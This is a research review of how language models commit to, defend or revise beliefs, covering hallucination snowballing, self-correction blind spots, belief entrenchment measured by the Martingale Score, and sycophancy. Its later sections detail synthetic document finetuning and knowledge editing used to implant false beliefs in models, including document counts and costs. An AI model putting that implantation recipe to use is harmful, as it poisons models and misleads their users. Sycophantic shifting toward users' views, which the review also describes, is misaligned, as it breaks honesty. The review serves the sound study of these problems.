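Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a document as its writer did. Someone who writes that a number isn't prime usually goes on to give its factors, and seldom retracts the claim in the next sentence. So after a "No" to the question of whether a number is prime, a factorization is a likely continuation, even if the number is prime.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give an example from GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

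"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. In a new session, GPT-4 recognized 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. Telling the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning nearly always included a claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

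An answer to one question can also influence a model's answer to another. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as the answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how that word changed the odds of a yes to a second question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The effect appeared in all 22 open models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

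The effect isn't always a mistake. In the main version of the experiment, the model was prompted to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. People who call chess a sport may well be more likely to call it demanding, so the first answer is evidence about the person whose answers the model is predicting. But it is not evidence about chess, so a model is mistaken if it treats its own guess as a reason to believe the next claim.

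Sycophancy, the tendency to shift toward a user's stated views, differs from a model's deference to its own earlier answers. Researchers attribute sycophancy partly to post-training, in which human raters can reward a model for agreeing with them. Three of the models Armstrong tested had no such training, and their first answers still affected their second ones. Post-training seems to complicate the effect. In these three models, the internal signal left by the first answer pushed the second in the opposite direction for at most 21% of questions, compared with 14% to 49% in their post-trained versions. Sycophancy can also conflict with consistency when a user objects to an answer, because it makes the model more likely to abandon what it said earlier.

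### The same error in two places

To find out whether a model can't see an error or just doesn't correct it, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. He defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

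A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. In several standard collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". He also examined three collections written by reasoning models, and in two of them the typical reply contains 30 or more of these words. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models were already able to correct many of these errors.

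However, Tsui had planted these errors, and many were easy to spot. When he took errors that models had made themselves and moved them to the user's turn, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known the right answer to the rest. Models are likely to miss popular falsehoods, because a model that believes a falsehood will also accept it from a user.

### Hiding the first answer

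Researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it, which is hard to do with people because they remember what they said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx", presented advice from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and asked for a final choice. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

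The table shows how often the final choice differed from the first.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cities, all types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview stuck to visible answers too.

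Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma was only copying the visible answer, in which case it should have copied wrong answers just as readily. They asked it to pick the even number from a pair, an easy task, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The second explanation was that anything in the prompt outweighs what the model remembers. But the effect was about as large with the invented cities, where all the information was in the prompt.

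The same model gave too much weight to disagreement. With two options, a Bayesian should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Someone who is 75% sure, and hears that an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, has odds of

3/1 × 3/7 = 9/7

which is still 56% for the original answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence had been above about 96%. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually changed its answer when its confidence was below 77%. Across all levels of accuracy, it moved 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule requires after disagreement, but only 1.1 times as far after agreement.

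Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate tendencies, one to stick with a visible answer and one to overreact to contradiction. They argue that the overreaction isn't plain sycophancy, because sycophancy should exaggerate agreement as well. The prompt's contents can therefore make a model look stubborn or pliable, and neither behavior shows how well the model has judged its prior.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

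The last row of the table suggests that Gemma defended the answer only because it attributed the answer to itself. Other experiments on authorship have had mixed results.

In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026), seven models wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered a question and, if it was right, read one of its own arguments for a wrong option. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. When the models were also told that they had written the argument in an earlier session, this rate rose for all seven, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

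Telling models that they had written the opposing argument thus made them less likely to keep their first answers, because that argument also seemed to be their own. This reaction is partly reasonable, since the researchers told the model that it had produced the argument when asked the same question, which suggests that it had once reached a different conclusion. They did not mention that they had told it which option to defend.

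Labels have a smaller effect when a model only has to judge an answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 40 versions of various models the same answers, credited either to the model itself or to another one. The models rated answers credited to themselves 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a separate test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer regardless of its label, but those errors may have been too easy to correct for the test to reveal a preference.

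A label is also weaker than real authorship, where the model's context includes the whole writing process. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models from four families wrote drafts and then, in the same conversation, decided whether to accept a correction that the researchers had verified. They rejected 15.3% of the corrections, while fresh models rejected 20.4% for the same drafts. The difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what attachment to one's own work would produce.

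The results may be mixed because models rely on who wrote a text when they have little other evidence. Gemma couldn't look up the latitude of an obscure town, but a model can check whether a correction makes a draft follow its instructions. Frequency bias is closer to the first case, because the model usually has only its memory to check a familiar claim against.

### Beliefs that should not drift

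A reasoning model may favor an answer long before it states one. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes "committed failures", in which a model settles on a wrong path early in its reasoning. Signals from the early part of the text predict these failures better than the same signals from the whole text. Committed failures were the most common type in the study, with examples from five model families.

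Settling early isn't necessarily irrational, since the first impression may be right and further thought may support it. In a single case it is hard to tell justified confidence from stubbornness. Over many cases, however, there is a test. It rests on the martingale property, which says that a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief:

E[later belief | present belief = p] = p

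Suppose you think there is a 60% chance of rain and are about to read a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. There is a 56% chance that the forecast will predict rain. If it does, your belief will rise to about 86%, and if it doesn't, your belief will fall to about 27%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 60%. If you expected the forecast to leave you at 70% on average, you should already be at 70%. A rational belief can move a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the belief itself.

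He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a measurement. For each question, they record a belief *b* between 0 and 1 and the change Δ*b* after some reasoning, and fit the line

Δb = M × b + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. With *n* questions, the usual least-squares estimate is

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

A rational reasoner should score about 0. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment, a systematic tendency to revise beliefs in the direction they already lean. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move toward one another.

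At a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart are 0.55 apart after one step of reasoning. With a constant of −0.05, for example, a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.83 and one of 0.3 falls to 0.28. The gap can keep growing over a long answer because the score applies to each step.

### Drift in six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models worked on three kinds of question: forecasts of events after their training, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated the model's confidence in the claim at that point.

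Each model was tested with a prompt to hold to its first view, a prompt encouraging critical thinking, and a prompt with no added instruction. With chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had positive scores. The three exceptions were all in the paper reviews under the prompt to hold to the first view, where one would least expect them.

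The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking made little difference. Across all setups, the mean was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with the prompt to hold to the first view. The margins of error overlap. On forecasts, the critical-thinking prompt lowered the scores of three models and raised those of the other three.

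Results from debate were less consistent. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. Exposure to opposing arguments may prevent some of the drift, but scores were usually positive in debates on the other two kinds of question.

Entrenchment was correlated with less accurate forecasts. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. For chain-of-thought forecasts, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0 and above 0.25 at 0.04. They report that they could not demonstrate this link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The comparison is between setups, so it doesn't prove that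 entrenchment caused the errors, and something else might have caused both.

A positive score can also arise when a model's initial estimates are underconfident. Suppose a model starts at 60% on questions where 80% would be justified, and at 40% where 20% would be. Good reasoning would move these estimates toward 80% and 20%, which would produce a positive score. This would still violate the martingale property, since the model should have started with more confident estimates, but the reasoning would have improved them. However, forecasts were worse in the more entrenched setups, which is evidence against underconfidence being the whole explanation.

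### When new facts contradict an answer

The models that He and colleagues studied received no new facts as they reasoned. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models new facts one at a time and calculated the correct answer after each. For example, they might tell a model that kitylus are normally atool, ask whether a particular kitylu is atool, and then tell the model that this kitylu is an exception. The names are meaningless, so the models couldn't have learned these facts in pretraining.

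When a model had just answered yes, the researchers compared its accuracy after a fact that supported this answer with its accuracy after a fact that defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them with and without extended thinking, on reasoning about rules with exceptions and about properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories. The gap in accuracy indicated confirmation bias in 17 of the 19 combinations of model, thinking setting and reasoning type for which they could calculate it.

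| Model | Gap on rules with exceptions | Gap on hierarchies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Extended thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias on rules with exceptions. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning entrenches beliefs, because these puzzles have provable answers. A model that works through the rules again can discover its mistake, whereas further thought about a contested opinion may only turn up more arguments for it. Extended reasoning may also have helped in the other study, where DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models built for it, had the lowest scores on ChangeMyView, at about 0.05. Thinking doesn't always help, however, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a gap of 0.67.

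Calling this confirmation bias may overstate the result. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after nearly every supporting fact and wrong after nearly every defeating one, so its gap would be close to 1 without weighing any evidence. GPT-5.1 behaved almost this way, correctly changing its answer after only 3.5% of the defeating facts.

Some models labeled a fact as weakening their answer but kept the answer anyway. GPT-5-mini labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. These labels also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about a fact's effect before asking for the answer, Gemma 4 31B's labeling accuracy fell from 97% to 26%. The ability to identify evidence against an answer may therefore be fragile, and it does not ensure that the model changes the answer.

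### Models that overreact to data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, reached the opposite conclusion about entrenchment. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction, or of building blocks for a protein or other molecule. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first gave to each ingredient being part of the best combination.

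All five models had negative Martingale Scores, which means that they overreacted to new results. A second measure also showed overreaction. For a rational reasoner, the total squared movement of its beliefs should equal, on average, the reduction in its uncertainty, and the models' beliefs moved more than that. They moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds.

The researchers also varied how much the models could draw on their pretraining. One prompt named the chemicals, another replaced most names with labels such as "ligand 1", and a third recast the problem as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The models overreacted in all three versions, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing chemistry.

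These results apply to a different situation from the one He and colleagues studied, because these models had new measurements to respond to. The models also tended to propose combinations close to those already listed in the prompt, even when their stated aim was to explore. They explored more when Akke and colleagues replaced the list with access to a statistical tool. Giving too much weight to whatever is in the context could explain both findings, since it would produce entrenchment when the context contains mainly the model's own reasoning and overreaction when it contains new data. However, this explanation doesn't fit well with Gemma's lack of response to a visible answer credited to another model.

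### How measurement error changes the score

A Martingale Score depends on a judge's readings of beliefs, which contain errors. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be a model's true beliefs before and after a step, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the judge's errors, which are independent of each other and of the beliefs. The measured first belief and the measured change are

b₁ + e₁  and  (b₂ − b₁) + e₂ − e₁

The first error appears in both, with opposite signs. If the judge reads the first belief as too high, the belief will seem to fall afterward, and if it reads it as too low, the belief will seem to rise. This pushes the slope down. With many questions, and with σ² as the variance of the errors, the measured score approaches

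(Cov(b₂ − b₁, b₁) − σ²) / (Var(b₁) + σ²)

The covariance is 0 for a rational reasoner, so the measured score is negative and the reasoner appears to overreact. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for true beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the score is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14.

Akke and colleagues correct for this with a third reading, taken one step earlier. Its error is independent of the errors in the measured change, so they use

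M = Cov(Δb, earlier b) / Cov(b, earlier b)

They checked the correction on a simulated reasoner that followed Bayes' rule exactly. With artificial noise added, its score was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. The five models' scores were still negative after the correction.

Independent errors therefore can't explain the positive scores of He and colleagues. Such errors would have made the scores understate the entrenchment. With the invented figures above, a measured score of 0.075 would correspond to a true score of about 0.25.

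But the errors may not be independent, because the same judge reads successive parts of the same text. If it makes an identical error both times, the error cancels out of the measured change and only shrinks the score toward zero. It would be worse if models write more firmly as they go on and the judge mistakes firmer wording for stronger belief, because the score would then be positive even if no belief had changed. He et al. compared GPT-4o's readings with those of two people on about 20 problems each and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. These high correlations suggest that random error is limited, but people could misread firm wording in the same way.

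### Where the first answer came from

None of these experiments tested whether a model is less likely to revise a belief that appeared more often in its pretraining text. Many of the first answers had nothing to do with frequency. Armstrong and Tsui wrote theirs into the model's turn, and Gemma defended its answers about cities that don't exist. A model that defers to its own text would preserve a random guess just as well as a frequency-biased answer.

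Hiding the first answer doesn't remove frequency bias either. A model might count 29 letters as 30 because "30" is common in text. If the researcher hides that answer and has the model count again, it will still have the same prior, so it may well give the same answer.

The Martingale Score can miss such a bias completely. A model that is 90% sure of every popular falsehood, and stays at 90% however long it reasons, scores exactly 0 because its beliefs never change. Suppose instead that it notices partway through its reasoning that it may hold these beliefs only because the claims are often repeated. If it then moves its 90% beliefs to 60% and its 10% beliefs to 40%, its score is −0.75, which counts as a severe overreaction. An ideal reasoner would have discounted the repetition from the start. For a model that has not, a negative score on questions where its training text was skewed could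 be a sign of the doubt researchers are looking for.

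## Beliefs implanted by editing and finetuning

Researchers seldom know which of a model's beliefs come from repetition, but they can implant one themselves. They choose a false claim, train a model on thousands of documents that treat it as true, and test whether the model can still reach the right answer. They know the right answer and how often the false claim appeared in those documents, and they can compare the model with a copy saved before this training.

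In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly they contradict a model's existing knowledge.

| Class | Claims | Example | What opposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | No training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections from its constitution | Some training text, but no basic knowledge |
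| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

Claims about events after the cutoff are the weakest test, because the original model often found the false version plausible already.

### Three ways to implant a claim

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description for a claim about stock traders, for instance, includes an invented scientist named Elena Marconi and an analysis of 14 million trades. They then tried three methods of making the model believe each claim.

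The simplest method was a system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

Another method, knowledge editing, changes the network's parameters directly. At least 17 papers on the subject appeared in 2023 alone, according to Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Early methods overwrote one fact at a time, and a later one called MEMIT changed many at once. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT. It treats one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A pattern of activity that represents the subject, the key k, retrieves another pattern that leads to the answer, the value. To change the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, AlphaEdit takes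 three steps:

1. It looks for the layer whose activity determines the original answer.
2. It records the key for the subject at that layer, and the value v* that would lead to "450°F".
3. It solves for a change Δ to the matrix that satisfies

(W + Δ)k = v*  and  ΔK = 0

The columns of K are keys from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second equation keeps the layer's response to those keys unchanged, so that the edit doesn't damage other knowledge. AlphaEdit handles only short statements about a subject and an object, so the researchers had to split each description into many edits.

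The third method was synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. The researchers then trained the model under study on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a short tag, which the model read but was not trained to predict. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per claim.

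The model usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a few documents worked almost as well as using many different documents, but this was not true for egregious claims. With the same amount of training, belief in a made-up programming convention was 80% when the model trained on 40,000 documents once and 50% when it trained on 2,000 documents many times.

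The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant the claim (r² was near 0.6 on most tests). The model's own 1-to-10 rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. The explicit ratings therefore left out some of the information in the model's probabilities about how easily a claim could be implanted.

### How far an implanted claim spreads

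A model might repeat an implanted claim without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Belief depth has three parts: how generally the model applies the claim, how well the claim holds up when challenged, and how closely the network's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

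The tests of generality used tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. System prompts and SDF usually passed these tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF models trained on the false law of gravity even changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

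The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description repeated the claim about as readily as a model trained with ordinary SDF, but it applied the claim less often.

The effects of SDF do not always spread this far. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on directly related questions but not its behavior on practical tasks. These documents promoted attitudes more than single facts, which may explain the difference.

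Work on editing has a longer record of measuring what follows from a new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for whether a model also updates related facts. In *SUIT* (2025), two editing methods had these results after 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects:

| What the question tests | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
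| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact, with the subject under another name | 100% | 13.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same (preservation) | 100% | 7.4% |
| Facts that should stay the same (relation specificity) | 59.7% | 22.0% |
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Two-step questions, one type | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Two-step questions, another type | 0% | 0% |

AlphaEdit scored 100% and 59.7% on the two tests of whether other facts stay the same, but it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on each test of what follows from the edit. These results may be connected, since a method designed to preserve other knowledge can also preserve beliefs that the new fact contradicts. Other editing methods have this problem too. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls as the number of logical steps from the edit grows.

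*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) attributes the failures to how networks store facts. An edit spreads to facts that depend on similar parameters, even if they are logically unrelated to the edit or contradict it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) partly supports this explanation. With most of the five editing methods tested, edits spread better between facts whose parameters had tended to change together in pretraining, although this was only a correlation.

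An incomplete edit leaves a model with contradictory beliefs, and the model could in principle use the contradictions to find the false one. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) leaves fewer contradictions because the documents also change the model's beliefs about the consequences of the implanted claim.

### What ought to change after an edit

When a model learns a new fact, it is often unclear which of its other beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact alone doesn't determine which. Philosophers have debated for decades how to choose among such possibilities.

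An edit also comes without the context people use to judge a claim. If somebody said the Space Needle is in London, a listener would consider who was speaking and what evidence they had. An editing method receives only the sentence and must make the model accept it. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers haven't settled whether a good model should accept every edit or resist those from untrustworthy sources. A model that doubts what it learned by repetition would need to resist them.

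They also question whether training teaches models to revise beliefs at all. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and predicting it doesn't require the model to replace an old belief with a new one and work out the consequences. A few more steps of the same training may therefore change an answer without causing anything like rational revision. They also cite contrary evidence that models can learn to rely more on definitions with a reliable tag.

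To obtain a standard for comparison, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the correct revision was known. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely, as a person's place of education did for their occupation. They gave the same sentences to a Bayesian calculator. If a person has N sentences about their education, n of which name a particular school, and there are m possible schools, its probability for that school is

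(n + 1) / (N + m)

The probability of an occupation then comes from adding up over the schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

In an invented example, 70% of a film school's graduates become producers, compared with 10% of a politics college's graduates. If the calculator assigns a 95% probability to someone having attended the film school and 5% to the college, it computes a 67% chance that she is a producer. An edit that swaps the 95% and 5% should lower this to 13%.

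The language model did not make such inferences. After an edit, it gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the correct new answer to that question only 1% of the time. The model was tiny, and it had not learned the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" even before the edits, so larger models may do better.

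Even a model that matched the calculator perfectly would not doubt its training data in the sense that matters here. The calculator treats every sentence as a separate observation and an edit as up to 1,000 more, so it would count 900 copies of one claim as 900 pieces of evidence. The comparison tests whether a model draws the right conclusions from a belief but not whether it should have accepted that belief.

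### "You were just finetuned on something false"

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning could make a model question an implanted belief. They asked open questions about the claim, then repeated them with a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false." The prompt told the model to use common sense and first principles and to answer with what it actually believed, not what it had been taught. It did not identify the false claim, so the model had to work out whether the question concerned it.

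The warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models. When the false claim had come from a system prompt instead, belief fell substantially.

Kansas voters defeated the abortion amendment, with 59% against it. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information", and added that a six-week abortion ban had followed. The model given the false claim in its prompt answered correctly, as did the AlphaEdit model, which also wrote that it wasn't bound by any finetuning.

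The researchers also tried stronger warnings, telling the model that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and then that it should cross-examine even its deeply held beliefs. SDF models' belief in the implanted claims fell a little further. Asking for scrutiny in the user's message instead of the system prompt made little difference.

The SDF models were probably not just pretending that the claim was true. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend, it answered direct questions as if the claim were true but often dropped the claim when told to examine its beliefs. It also dropped many claims when a wrong answer could have caused real harm, whereas SDF models more often kept them.

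However, a small drop in belief can be rational. If the false claim could concern any of 1,000 subjects, the warning alone implies only a 0.1% chance that it concerns the subject of the question. A model that can't tell which belief is suspect has little reason to abandon any particular one. An ideal reasoner would have more evidence, since older training text contradicted most of the claims and the question itself was a hint. The SDF models may have accepted the warning but failed to detect which belief was false.

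The request to use first principles also suits some claims better than others. A model can work out that an inverse cube law of gravity would disrupt the planets' orbits, but it can't work out from common sense how Kansas voted, so it has to recall what it read before the finetuning.

A full test would also include models finetuned on true claims. If it used only false claims, a model that dropped any belief after a warning would do very well, just as an overcorrected model does well on lists of 29 letters.

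### Using a false law and recognizing it

SDF models sometimes express a false belief in one task and reject it in another. The model finetuned on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

The finetuning had therefore not erased what the model knew about gravity. One explanation is that the model retained both laws and the task determined which one it used. To solve a physics problem, it needed a formula, and it had just been finetuned on 40,000 documents containing the wrong one. When asked for criticism, it was looking for an error and had only a few lines of text to search.

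This worked much less well for plausible claims. The researchers gave the Kansas model its own false answer, told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was false. The model raised a muddled objection about the six-week ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Pointing to the right passage evidently helps only when the model has strong knowledge that conflicts with the passage. That is ordinary error-checking, which a model could do without suspecting its training data.

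In some cases, models found more errors in a text when the researchers attributed it to another model than when they attributed it to the model itself. The difference was moderate, but it fits Tsui's finding that models correct a user's errors more readily than their own.

Debate had little effect on most SDF beliefs. Over four turns, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the finetuned model that its claim was false. The SDF models often argued back with details from their training documents. Models with the claim in their prompt gave it up more often. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained a model to accept any fact in its prompt, but that model still resisted challenges less well than SDF models did.

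But the arguments in these debates were not always good. In the Kansas example, the opponent objected that such a narrow result could hardly have changed the law at once, but never mentioned the real result, so it was reasonable to hold out against that argument. The models' resistance is more worrying in a separate test that used true facts that conflicted with the implanted claim. They often said the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both beliefs.

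### Thinking longer

Slocum and colleagues next tested whether longer reasoning would weaken an SDF model's implanted beliefs. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways: by asking for up to 30 steps, by asking for deeper analysis, by telling it to imagine thinking for up to a full working day, and by forcing it to use a set number of tokens. None of these consistently reduced its belief in the claims. The researchers stopped extending the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself.

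The model changed sides mid-reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved from the false belief to the true one on egregious claims and from the true belief to the false one on more plausible claims, so more reasoning sometimes led it to the wrong answer. In one example, Qwen recalled that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, considered both 350°F and 450°F, and chose 450°F. It identified the conflict but did not examine why it held two incompatible beliefs.

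Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for criticizing their existing beliefs. Such training rewards correct answers to math and programming problems, which seldom require a model to question where a fact came from. In several model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the facts implanted by SDF as strongly as smaller ones, or more so. The GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers finetuned on conversations instead of documents, believed them most strongly. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check their beliefs more effectively.

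When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models' belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But the original model, which had never learned the false claims, shifted toward them by about as much when the search returned a detailed account of the falsehood. The SDF models therefore probably changed their answers because they trusted search results in general, not because they had begun to doubt their finetuning.

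### Warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the synthetic documents to attribute their claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The three versions implanted the claims equally well. If models judged sources as they learned, documents from famous institutions should have implanted the claims more deeply than anonymous ones. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but this changed more than the documents' apparent authority.

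The content of the documents mattered more. The researchers began with poor documents, some inconsistent or vague, and had a model revise them with different aims. Revisions that made the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly strengthened belief in it a great deal, while revisions that made them more realistic had much less effect.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models prefer facts from newspapers to facts from novels. But Li and colleagues gave their model two contradictory versions of each fact, so it could favor the one from the more credible source. The SDF documents for each claim all agreed, and a model with only one version to learn might learn it whatever its source.

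An even stronger test put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the disclaimer also identified the false statements. Both disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the models could easily recognize the documents as untrustworthy, but they apparently didn't use this ability while learning.

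The training method may explain this. After each disclaimer, the document still stated the claim, and the model was trained to predict it. Nothing else in the training text showed that the claim was wrong. In the experiments with reliable and unreliable tags, by contrast, the tags helped the model predict later answers, so training encouraged it to learn what they meant.

One kind of warning did prevent the belief from forming. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt stated that the claim was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the prompt, the model no longer stated the claim. They suggest that training had changed only how the model played a role. A model can thus learn to repeat a false statement without believing it, but in this case it needed an explicit instruction to pretend.

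Slocum and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model about SDF would protect it. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method, then used SDF on it. The implanted beliefs were as strong as they were without the earlier training. Adding the post to the prompt of a model that had already been through SDF did not weaken its implanted beliefs either. The explanation did not lead either model to detect its own false beliefs.

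### Beliefs that pass the tests

The last part of belief depth concerns internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claims. After SDF, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the probe gave similar results for claims in a system prompt, which models abandon easily, so passing it is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

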